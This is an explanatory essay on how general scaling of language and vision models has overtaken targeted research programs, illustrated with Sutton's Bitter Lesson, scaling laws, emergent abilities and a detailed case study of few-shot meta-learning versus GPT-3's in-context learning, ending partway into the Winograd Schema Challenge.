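# When Targeted AI Research Programs Are Overtaken by General Scaling

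## What it means for scale to overtake a research program

Researchers in artificial intelligence have often built a method for one specific ability, such as recognizing speech or playing chess, and then seen a larger or more general system do as well or better. A small example comes from Word in Context, a test in which a model decides whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, so guessing scores about 50%. In 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even after one worked example. GPT-3 reads text from left to right and learns by predicting what comes next. Its developers suspected that this design was the problem and suggested training a model of about the same size that reads in both directions. Two years later Google's PaLM, which keeps the left-to-right design, scored clearly above chance. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and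 colleagues (2022) attribute the change to size, noting that the ability appeared when PaLM grew from 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 540 billion.

GPT-3's developers may still have diagnosed the problem correctly. They suspected that the training objective was partly responsible, and they named denoising, in which a model learns to restore damaged passages, as the alternative. Wei and colleagues also describe later work in which a short extra round of denoising brought out several other abilities with modest additional compute. So the redesign may well have been a way to get the same result with less compute, even though it turned out not to be necessary.

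A *targeted program* is a line of research that designs methods, data or architectures for one specified ability. *Scale* means growth in training compute, data and model size, together with general improvements in training that nobody aimed at that ability. An *incidental capability* is an ability that a model acquires without being trained for it specifically. A general model has *overtaken* a targeted program when it matches or beats the program on the program's own tests. This can happen even if the program's ideas were right, and even if the general model's builders used them.

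### Sutton's argument

The best-known statement of the pattern is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what works). Sutton argues that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, yet most researchers work as if the amount available to them were constant. If it were, building human knowledge of the domain into a system would be one of the few ways to improve it, and Sutton grants that doing so always helps in the short term. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it pull ahead. Sutton names two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation, search and learning.

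Sutton says that knowledge-based systems could in principle use more computation too, and that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other". In practice, built-in knowledge complicates a system and makes it harder to combine with general methods. Researchers also have limited time to divide between the two approaches, and they become attached to the one they chose.

The evidence is four pieces of history:

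- In chess, massive and deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to exploit human understanding of the game, and they took it badly.
- Go followed some twenty years later. Here search worked together with self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns to estimate who is winning.
- In speech recognition, entrants in a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defense research agency, used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to hidden Markov models, a statistical method that did much more computation. Deep learning later went further in the same direction.
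- In computer vision, researchers first looked for edges, for simple solid shapes, or for hand-designed descriptions of image patches known as SIFT features. Neural networks that learn their own features replaced all of these.

Sutton calls the losing side's work in games and speech "a colossal waste of researcher's time". He objects to building in how researchers think that they themselves think, not to human design in general. People still have to invent the search procedures and the learning rules. Even his vision example keeps a built-in assumption, convolution, which applies the same small filter everywhere in an image because a cat looks the same wherever it appears. According to *Scaling*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety center CeSIA, improvements that make better use of computation are in the spirit of the lesson. Examples include a better optimizer and the transformer,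 the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. The chapter applies the lesson's warning to engineering that writes knowledge of one domain into the system. This distinction is helpful but blurry, since the transformer's inventors developed it for machine translation.

The essay generalizes from four fields that Sutton chose because they fit his argument. It doesn't count the cases in which built-in knowledge kept its lead, and critics have objected on this and other grounds. It also gives no timeline beyond "in the long run," which is little help to someone who needs a working speech recognizer in three years.

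Sutton's examples also differ from the story of Word in Context in what the builders were aiming at. The builders of the 1997 chess machine used a general method, but they aimed it only at chess, so by the definitions above they ran a targeted program. PaLM's builders did not aim at Word in Context. Cheap computation and search don't explain how a system comes to do something that nobody set it to do. The explanation requires looking at how developers train language models.

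### Pretraining, post-training and scaling laws

Training comes in two broad stages. In *pretraining* the model works through an enormous body of general text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then nudges the parameters so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. The measure of error is the *loss*, the average of the negative logarithm of those probabilities:

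$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, and one that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero. *Post-training* then shapes the pretrained model's behavior, for example with human ratings of its answers or reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

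Incidental capabilities mostly come from pretraining. A model predicts the next token in a page of French with an English translation beneath it more accurately if it has some skill at translation, so training develops that skill even though no one chose it as a goal. A user can then get the model to translate with a written prompt. Nearly everyone in the field measures performance with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test items with a fixed way of scoring. Wei and colleagues list cases in which a general model, given only a few examples in its prompt, beat the best model that researchers had trained specially for a benchmark. GPT-3 did so on two sets of questions, PaLM on three tests of arithmetic reasoning, and the image-and-text model Flamingo on six tests of answering questions about pictures.

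What made developers willing to pay for ever larger models was the regularity of the loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss falls as a power law in model size, in the amount of data, and in compute, provided that neither of the other two is the bottleneck. For compute $C$, spent in the best way, the law is

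$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where $C_c$ is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. The exponent is tiny. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$, a reduction of 11%, and halving the loss would take $2^{20}$ times the compute, about a million. Returns that poor sound like a reason to stop. But the trend held over many orders of magnitude, so a developer could work out in advance roughly what loss a much larger budget would buy. The shape of the network, meanwhile, hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Why the loss follows a power law at all remains unclear, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

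Forecasting a model's loss does not predict its abilities, though. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues call an ability *emergent* if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2023 objection by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues that the jumps may come from the scoring. An all-or-nothing score gives no credit for getting two digits out of three, while smoother measures improve steadily. Wei and colleagues had also found six tasks where the loss improved at model sizes too small for accuracy to have moved. They doubted that scoring fully explained the jumps, because jumps also appear on classification tasks, which have no partly right answers.

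Both sides have a point here, and for someone running a targeted program it may not matter much who wins. The benchmark that the program's members watched stayed flat at chance and gave no warning. (Emergent and incidental are different properties, incidentally. An ability can arrive smoothly and still be one that nobody trained for.)

### Why scale is more than compute

The results of scaling depend on how developers divide compute between model size and data, and on the quality of that data, as well as on the total amount of compute. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. In CeSIA's summary, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and the dataset only twice as large. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.1 each. Their 70-billion-parameter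 model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same compute and without targeting any particular ability. Similarly, Wei and colleagues count 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and another Google model, LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. Better data is one likely reason for PaLM's advantage on these tasks.

How much do such improvements add up to? Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each of 179 models, and then assumed that

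$$\text{capability} = k \log F + b$$

where $F$ is training compute and $b$ stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To find $k$ they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The models within each family share a training recipe, so only compute should separate them. That gave $k \approx 0.168$. Among leading models $b$ rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability shrank by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$ every year. The uncertainty is very wide, from no improvement to a factor of 50, since it rests on an estimate of $k$ from three families that disagree with each other.

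In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, who had co-led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of the figures behind the argument. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower, 137 to 149. The two companies measure loss on different data, so comparisons within one company are more reliable. Reinforcement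 learning after pretraining accounts for much of the difference in scores.

The timing fits, since the best score on Epoch AI's own index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, according to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That was roughly when reasoning models appeared and the leading labs turned toward reinforcement learning. CeSIA still quotes a 2024 estimate that 35% of the gains in language models came from algorithms and 65% from scale. Kaplan's statement suggests that the balance has tipped since, though the two are not strictly comparable because the older estimate concerns pretraining.

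None of this makes compute unimportant, and Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. One reason is that finding better algorithms takes compute as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{research labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{compute for experiments})^{0.45}$$

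so that doubling the experiments alone would speed up progress by about 37%. Another reason is that many algorithmic ideas pay off only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers: a technique might save 10% at $10^{20}$ operations and make training four times as efficient at $10^{25}$. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress among the innovations it covers to one change, from an older recurrent design called the LSTM to the transformer, and likewise finds gains that depend on scale. A small laboratory could test such an idea honestly and throw it away.

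"Scale overtook the research program" is usually shorthand for other people improving something more general, with a great deal of compute and quite a few good ideas. This is compatible with Sutton's view, since he always counted learning as one of the two methods that matter. It does count against the cruder reading that only size made the difference.

### What to ask of each case

Whether a general model has overtaken a program depends first on whether both faced the same task under comparable conditions. Ho and colleagues warn that scores depend heavily on the prompt, on the scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools or try again) and on how much compute the model may spend on answering. Even small changes to a test can reverse a finding. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular falsehoods, first seemed to show larger GPT-3 models doing worse. Gopher later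 did substantially better than chance at 280 billion parameters, but on a multiple-choice version. On Word in Context, GPT-3 reached about 55% on the practice questions when it saw several examples, but the advantage disappeared on the official test.

Whether a general model was trained for a task is often a matter of degree, because pretraining data is so broad. Wei and colleagues found that answering questions in Persian required both a model of 62 billion parameters and PaLM's training data, which had more non-English text than LaMDA's. That ability was perhaps mostly incidental. Post-training makes it harder to call an ability incidental, because developers now run reinforcement learning directly on mathematics and code. A model that has practiced on thousands of mathematics problems may beat a specialized system fairly, but the result should not be called a by-product.

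The compute used by targeted programs and general scaling is hard to compare. PaLM took roughly eight times GPT-3's training compute, but Google did not spend it on Word in Context, so the extra compute for that one task was close to zero. Researchers in a targeted program have to choose between building an ability now and waiting for someone else's general model to have it. Building it now often looks like a better choice than the reputation of targeted work suggests. One research group found that training on written instructions helped only models of about 68 billion parameters or more, and another soon got similar behavior from a model of 11 billion. OpenAI's InstructGPT work, which trained models on human feedback, produced a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers human raters preferred to those of much larger models. An ability that arrives years earlier, in a model that more people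 can afford to run, can be worth having even if a general model matches it later.

Finally, scaling usually leaves part of the problem unsolved. PaLM's result on Word in Context was "above random", which is far from solving the task. Wei and colleagues point out that an ability can appear and then level off short of what users need, and that tasks far from anything in the training data may never come within reach. They were right not to predict when particular tasks would be solved, because their 2022 list of tasks that defeated every language model included challenging mathematics, at which general models have since become very good. What remains may also be the part that the targeted program cared about most. For example, a program to make image classifiers safe against deliberate attack gets little from a general model that is merely more accurate on ordinary photographs.

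## Few-shot learning: engineered meta-learning and in-context learning

Few-shot learning means learning a new task from a handful of examples. People do this all the time, but an ordinary neural network trained from scratch on five pictures will mostly memorize them. From about 2016, the main targeted program was *meta-learning*, which trains a system on many small tasks so that it learns the next one from few examples. In 2020, GPT-3 picked up new language tasks from examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token. A common account is that scale therefore made meta-learning pointless.

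That version treats three separate developments as one. Image researchers found that ordinary pretraining on the same data worked about as well as meta-learning, without any increase in scale. Others then added outside data and used larger networks, and scores rose much more. The third development, GPT-3, was not evaluated on the image tests.

### The N-way K-shot test

The standard test is *N-way K-shot classification*, where N is the number of new classes and K is the number of labeled examples of each. In a 5-way 1-shot task, the tester picks five classes that were not in the model's training data, such as malamutes, ants, bookshops, scoreboards and trifles. The model gets one labeled photograph of each (the *support set*) and has to sort other photographs (the *query set*) into the five classes. Random guessing gives 20% accuracy. In a 5-shot task, the model gets 25 labeled photographs,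 five per class. The tester averages the accuracy over hundreds of randomly drawn tasks.

Most of the comparisons below use miniImageNet, a set of 100 classes with 600 small color images each, taken from the large photograph collection ImageNet. Researchers train on 64 of the classes, tune their settings on 16 and test on the remaining 20. (An older dataset of handwritten characters, Omniglot, was nearly used up by 2017, with 5-way scores above 98%.)

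"Few-shot" is a slightly misleading name, because the model has 38,400 labeled training images to learn from before the test begins. The obvious approach is to train an ordinary classifier on the 64 training classes and hope that what it learns carries over. Meta-learning researchers instead used those classes to create thousands of artificial 5-way tasks that imitated the test. They called these tasks *episodes*, gave each its own support and query set, and trained the model to do well on them.

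### MAML and Prototypical Networks

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML, which searches for a good starting point: initial parameters $\theta$ from which one or a few ordinary training steps on a new task go a long way. One round of training works like this:

1. Draw a batch of tasks from the training classes.
2. For each task $i$, start from the shared $\theta$ and take a gradient step on the task's few labeled examples. This is the inner update, with step size $\alpha$:

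$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$$

3. Measure the loss of the adapted parameters $\theta_i'$ on other examples from the same task.
4. Move the shared $\theta$ in the direction that lowers these losses, summed over the tasks. This is the outer update, with step size $\beta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$$

At test time only the inner update runs.

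MAML differs from ordinary pretraining in the prime on $\theta_i'$ in the last formula. Pretraining would use $L_i(\theta)$, which favors parameters that already do well on average, while MAML favors parameters that do well after a step of learning. Doing this exactly requires second derivatives, since $\theta_i'$ itself contains a gradient, but Finn and colleagues found that leaving them out barely reduced accuracy (from 48.7% to 48.1% on 1-shot miniImageNet).

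The simplest MAML experiment shows when the distinction matters. Each task is a sine wave with a different height and horizontal shift, and the model has to predict the curve from a few points. A network pretrained on all the waves together fails to learn a useful representation, because the same input has a different right answer in each task. The MAML network could adapt from five points. Even when all the points came from one half of the range, it got the shape right in the other half.

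Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, took a simpler route, with no parameter updates at test time. A network $f_\phi$ turns each image into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. Each class $k$ then gets a prototype, which is the mean of the embeddings of its support images $S_k$:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f_\phi(x_i)$$

The closer a new image $x$ lies to a prototype, the more probable that class:

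$$p(y = k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-d(f_\phi(x), c_k))}{\sum_{k'} \exp(-d(f_\phi(x), c_{k'}))}$$

where $d$ is the squared distance. Suppose that embeddings have just two numbers, that two cats land at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and that two dogs land at (2, 2) and (2, 4). The prototypes are (1, 0) for cats and (2, 3) for dogs. A new image lands at (1, 1). It is equally far from both cats and from the first dog, so looking for the nearest single example would settle nothing. But its squared distance is 1 to the cat prototype and 5 to the dog prototype, which gives a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-4})$, or about 98%, for cat.

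Training adjusts $\phi$ over many episodes so that the right prototype is nearest. Snell and colleagues argued that with so little data a classifier needs a very simple *inductive bias* (the assumptions built into a learning method), in this case that each class forms a single cluster. Some small choices mattered quite a lot. Squared Euclidean distance did much better than the more common cosine similarity, and it helped to make the training episodes harder than the test, with 20 or 30 classes in each.

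Results on miniImageNet seemed to justify engineering methods specifically for few-shot learning. MAML scored 48.7% with one example per class and 63.1% with five, and Prototypical Networks scored 49.4% and 68.2%. In the comparison that Finn and colleagues published, the obvious alternative, fine-tuning an ordinary classifier on the support set, scored only 28.9% and 49.8%.

### Ordinary pretraining on the same images

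Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested whether MAML's starting point lets the network reorganize itself quickly for each new task, or whether the trained network already has good general features and only its last layer needs to adjust. They trained networks with MAML as usual, then froze every layer except the last at test time. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. Leaving the frozen layers out of the inner update during training as well gave similar scores, and training steps ran 1.7 times as fast. Even the last layer was unnecessary at test time, since comparing the embeddings of new images with those of the support images gave 48.0% and 62.2%.

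So on these benchmarks MAML's network mostly reuses features it already has. The same experiments suggest that training on episodes was still useful. Raghu and colleagues had refuted one explanation of MAML's lead, but they still found a lead when they trained the network as an ordinary classifier for comparison. With the same comparison rule, the classifier's features scored 39.7%, against 48.4% for features from MAML.

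A year later it was gone. In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary classifier on all 64 training classes, removed its last layer and froze the rest. For each test task they fitted a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to the embeddings of the support images. Training used no episodes. They also tried *distillation*, in which a second copy of the network learns to imitate the first copy's output probabilities as well as the true labels. These probabilities carry some extra information, for instance that a goat looks more like a horse than like an airplane.

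| Method | Network | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 4 layers, 32 filters each | 48.7% | 63.1% |
| Prototypical Networks | 4 layers, 64 filters each | 49.4% | 68.2% |
| Plain embedding | 4 layers, 64 filters each | 55.3% | 71.6% |
| MetaOptNet | ResNet-12 | 62.6% | 78.6% |
| Plain embedding | ResNet-12 | 62.0% | 79.6% |
| Plain embedding, distilled | ResNet-12 | 64.8% | 82.1% |

MAML's scores come from a much smaller network, so the 16-point gap between the first and last rows reflects both the method and the network. The fair comparison is with MetaOptNet, a leading meta-learning method that used the same ResNet-12, a network of twelve convolutional layers. The plain embedding is slightly behind MetaOptNet with one example and slightly ahead with five, so the two are effectively tied, and distillation puts the embedding ahead. With the small network, the plain embedding clearly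 beats Prototypical Networks, though some newer meta-learning methods of that size had reached about the same level. "Matched" is a fair summary for miniImageNet, but on the larger tieredImageNet the plain embedding led MetaOptNet by nearly four points with one example.

Ordinary training did much better here than it had for Raghu and colleagues a year earlier, probably in part because Tian and colleagues put more work into the baseline, though the networks also differed. With the ResNet-12 features held fixed, Tian and colleagues got 56.3% by picking the nearest support image. Switching to logistic regression raised that to 58.7%, rescaling all embeddings to the same length raised it to 61.6%, and adding altered copies of the support images raised it to 62.0%. These changes added almost six points without changing the network, as much as the gains reported for many new meta-learning methods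 over their predecessors.

Tian and colleagues also suggested why such a simple method works. The classes in different image tasks don't overlap, so one can merge all the small 5-way problems into one big classification problem and train on that. Sine-wave tasks can't be merged this way because the same input has different outputs in different tasks, which is the main reason to be careful about generalizing the result. Tian and colleagues wrote that their work does not negate progress in meta-learning, and that methods like MAML may still be the better choice in areas such as reinforcement learning. Finn and colleagues had found that MAML adapted much faster than a pretrained network in simulated robots learning to run in a given direction. In some cases pretraining was worse than starting from random parameters.

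Even for images, whether pretraining beats meta-learning is not fully settled. Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, compared ordinary pretraining with MAML on 21 benchmarks, using the same network and optimizer for both and training every model until it stopped improving. They measured the gap with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average accuracies divided by the standard deviation across tasks. Pretraining led by 0.09 on average on datasets whose tasks resemble each other, and MAML led by about 0.1 on more diverse datasets. Both gaps are under 0.2 and so count as small by convention.

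They conclude that diversity is a driving factor in which method wins. Such small averages seem like weak support for that, given how widely results vary across individual datasets. Pretraining led by as much as 1.2 on a set of flower photographs and MAML by as much as 1.0 on a set of birds, though both count as low-diversity datasets. It is safer to conclude that neither method has a general advantage when everything else is equal, and that nobody can yet predict very well which one will suit a given dataset.

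### Outside data and larger networks

All of these comparisons hold the training images fixed, which is the right way to compare algorithms. But anyone building a classifier in practice can download a network already trained on millions of photographs. In *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how much that helps. Their main network was a transformer adapted to images and pretrained on ImageNet with DINO, a method that needs no labels. DINO trains the network to give similar outputs for a small crop of a photograph and a larger crop of the same one.

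This network scored 88.8% on miniImageNet with one example per class and 97.0% with five, using prototypes computed from its existing embeddings and no episodic training. Two leading meta-learning methods on the usual small networks scored about 65% with one example and 81% with five. Training the pretrained network episodically, as in Prototypical Networks, raised its scores to 93.1% and 98.0%. When Hu and colleagues gave the two more sophisticated methods the same pretrained network, both did slightly worse than Prototypical Networks. The advantage that meta-learning algorithms had gained over the 2017 method in several years of work thus disappeared once the features were good enough.

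The improvement came from the data and the larger network together. The same transformer scored 49.1% with five examples per class when trained episodically without pretraining, compared with 73.7% for a small conventional network. The transformer was too large to learn from miniImageNet alone.

The test may not have been fair, though. The miniImageNet classes come from ImageNet, so the network had been pretrained on photographs of the test classes, but without their labels. Hu and colleagues concede that this violates the definition of the problem from a meta-learning point of view. They point out that CLIP, which was pretrained on captioned photographs from elsewhere, did about as well. That addresses overlap between the images, but a huge collection of captioned photographs is bound to include test classes such as dogs and bookshops.

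Tests on more unusual images give a better idea of how much outside data helps. On chest X-rays, with five conditions and five examples of each, the full pipeline scored 27.3%. Guessing would score 20%, and Prototypical Networks on a small network had scored 24.1%. Even with fifty examples of each condition, the pipeline reached only 41.4%. On photographs of crop diseases, it scored 93.0% with five examples. Few-shot learning looks nearly solved only when the new classes resemble something in the pretraining data.

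Episodic training also remained useful. On CIFAR-FS, a test with 32-by-32-pixel images, it raised the pretrained network's 1-shot score from 59.1% to 81.1%. Hu and colleagues advise practitioners that more pretraining data and a modern network will probably help more than keeping up with the latest few-shot algorithms. But their own pipeline uses the class-mean rule that Snell and colleagues published in 2017.

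### GPT-3's few-shot results

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, worked on the same problem in language. Models there were usually pretrained and then *fine-tuned*, which means trained further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples of one task. They wanted to avoid fine-tuning. With *in-context learning*, the user writes a few examples into the prompt, such as English sentences with their French translations, and then adds a new English sentence. The model continues the text without any change to its parameters.

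OpenAI had already tried this with GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with poor results. GPT-2 answered 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Brown and colleagues reasoned that the skill might improve with model size as steadily as the loss does, so GPT-3 is mostly an enlarged GPT-2. It has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, a slightly modified attention pattern, and room for 2,048 tokens of prompt, which typically fits 10 to 100 examples. It trained on 300 billion tokens, about 60% of them from a filtered crawl of the web and the rest from books, Wikipedia and pages that people had linked to. No part of its training was designed to resemble a meta-learning episode.

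The comparison below sets GPT-3, with examples in the prompt, against the best earlier systems that Brown and colleagues listed. The earlier systems were all fine-tuned for the task, except on LAMBADA.

| Test | What it asks for | GPT-3 | Earlier best |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | the last word of a passage | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| TriviaQA | answers to trivia questions | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| WebQuestions | short factual answers | 41.5% | 45.5% |
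| StoryCloze | the right ending for a short story | 87.7% | 91.8% |
| HellaSwag | the likeliest continuation | 79.3% | 85.6% |
| Natural Questions | answers to real search queries | 29.9% | 44.5% |

The TriviaQA result is perhaps the most impressive of these, because the fine-tuned system that GPT-3 beat could look up passages in an index of 21 million documents, while GPT-3 had to answer from memory. On other tests, GPT-3 usually came close to the specialized systems but didn't match them. Brown and colleagues reported that it did poorly on some tests even with examples, including ANLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and the reading comprehension sets RACE and QuAC. Some test questions were also in the training data because of a bug in the filter, and training the model again would have cost too much. A significant minority of LAMBADA was in the training text, although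 the paper's analysis suggested that this hardly affected the score.

GPT-3 thus overtook a few fine-tuned language systems on their own tests, but not MAML or Prototypical Networks on theirs, because it could not process images. It still made the N-way K-shot test look like a narrow version of the problem, since a user could describe nearly any language task in the prompt and try it without collecting training tasks or writing code.

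### The dispute over whether in-context learning is meta-learning

Brown and colleagues described GPT-3 in terms of meta-learning. Pretraining was the outer loop, in which the model acquires a broad range of skills, and reading the prompt was the inner loop, in which it adapts to a task. They deliberately used "meta-learning" loosely, and in a footnote they left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognizes one from training.

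The blogger nostalgebraist objected to this framing soon afterward in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020), arguing that "few-shot learning" is a misleading name because nobody learns French from a few dozen sentence pairs. On this view, if GPT-3 translates well after reading them, it could already translate, and the examples mostly made clear what the user wanted.

Some of the results from Brown and colleagues fit this view well. On LAMBADA the answer is always the last word of a sentence, but nothing indicates this to a language model, so it also assigns probability to words that would continue the sentence. Several fill-in-the-blank examples correct this. With them, a version of GPT-3 with only 2.7 billion parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 17 billion. With just one example, the full-size GPT-3 did worse than with none (72.5% against 76.2%). On WebQuestions its score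 rose from 14.4% without examples to 41.5% with them, and the examples can hardly have taught the model the facts.

But accuracy that climbs with each added example looks like learning. Can mere recognition produce such a curve? A Bayesian account says yes. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model treats the prompt as evidence about a hidden topic or task $t$ that generated it:

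$$p(y \mid x, \text{examples}) = \sum_t p(y \mid x, t)\; p(t \mid \text{examples})$$

The first factor is skill at the task, which has been fixed since pretraining. The second is the probability the model assigns to each task it might be facing. Suppose a model initially assigns 90% to task A and 10% to task B, and each example is ten times as probable under B. The probability of B rises to 53% after one example, 92% after two and 99% after three. Accuracy at task B would rise in much the same way, even though the model's skill at B had not changed.

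This account is incomplete if models can also do tasks that were not in their pretraining data. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested that case with small transformers and sequences of labeled Omniglot characters. The transformers could only label new characters correctly by using examples from earlier in the sequence. They learned to do this when the training data contained very many rare characters and when characters came in bursts, with the same one appearing several times in a sequence. When the data had few characters, evenly spread, they tended to memorize the labels in their parameters instead. Recurrent networks, an older design, did not learn to use the examples when trained on the same data.

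These are also properties of ordinary text. An article about an obscure village introduces the village's name and uses it a dozen times, while few other documents ever mention it. To predict such text well, a model has to learn from the preceding paragraphs. So natural language seems to contain something like the episodes that meta-learning researchers were building by hand, which would explain how GPT-3 acquired the ability incidentally. This also supports the meta-learning program's central idea, even if the program's methods did not produce GPT-3.

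More recent Bayesian work suggests that both camps were partly right. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on mixtures of simple tasks and compared their predictions with those of two idealized predictors. One assumes that the current task was in the training set, so it only has to recognize the task. The other assumes only that the task comes from the same general family, so it can infer a new task from the examples. A weighted blend of the two closely predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training. Theianbalance between them depended on how varied the training tasks were and how long training had lasted, with the model trading accuracy against the complexity of the strategy. It is much harder to check whether the same trade-off governs a large language model, because nobody can list its training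 tasks.

### Explicit meta-learning in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use explicit meta-learning where no large body of general data can produce few-shot learning on its own. The clearest success is TabPFN, a transformer that learned to make predictions for new tables by training on millions of synthetic ones. For language models, the natural target of meta-learning has moved from the parameters to the prompt. Companies cannot easily retrain a hosted model for every customer, but they can look for one good instruction that the model can use to turn any customer's history into a personal profile.

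Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* and got a negative result. They treated each user as a task. A frozen open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read a user's labeled history, wrote a short profile using the same instruction for every user, and then predicted the user's next choice. An automatic procedure repeatedly rewrote the instruction, keeping versions that worked well for 40 training users and choosing the final version based on 30 others. The researchers then tested it on 200 new users. In one benchmark, the model predicted which of 15 categories a user would give a news article, and in the other, how many stars a user would give a product.

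The evolved instruction did no better than the handwritten one it started from. It scored 76.5% on news categories, compared with 77.5% for the handwritten one, and its average error on ratings was 0.425 stars, compared with 0.400. Neither difference is statistically significant. The researchers also evolved an instruction on scrambled data, in which each training user's profile came from someone else's history. That instruction did about as well, scoring 74.0% on news categories, with an average error of 0.425 stars on ratings.

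Byrne and colleagues attribute this to what they call meta-objective collapse. By their measurements, the score that guided the search was the same whether a profile came from the right user's history or the wrong one's, so it gave the search no information about adaptation. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the failure. The gap between right and wrong histories on the news task was 3 percentage points, but with only 30 users, the confidence interval ran from −5 to +12. In their own test on 200 users, a handwritten method scored 74.5% with the right user's history, while profiles from a random user's history scored 66.5%. A real gap of 8 points would fit inside that interval, so the search may have had a usable signal that a sample of 30 users was too small to detect. The study also covers only one model, two tasks and one way of evolving prompts.

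The study's only large effect came from the simplest method, which skipped the profile and put the 20 most relevant items from the user's own history into the prompt. The average rating error fell to 0.250 stars. A short profile loses the details of how generously someone rates, which the model could learn from the raw examples through ordinary in-context learning.

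## Language understanding: tests built to resist statistics, and how the field reacted

Researchers built the few-shot image tests hoping neural networks would pass them, but several well-known language tests came from researchers who expected ordinary statistical learning to fall short. The Winograd Schema Challenge, from 2010, uses pronouns that seem to require common sense to interpret. SCAN, from 2017, uses commands that combine familiar words in new ways. Language models later did very well on both, though they needed a lot of help on SCAN.

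### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," readers take "it" to mean the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small," they take "it" to mean the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using sentence pairs like this to test whether a program understands language. He called them Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains the first example. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, some of whom helped create the test, recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022).

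A tester shows the program one sentence from each pair, picked at random, and asks what the pronoun refers to. This defeats many simple shortcuts. A program that always picks the nearest noun gets one sentence of each pair right, so on average it scores 50%, the same as guessing. Levesque also excluded pairs that simple word statistics could settle. A sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it was going so fast" doesn't qualify, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

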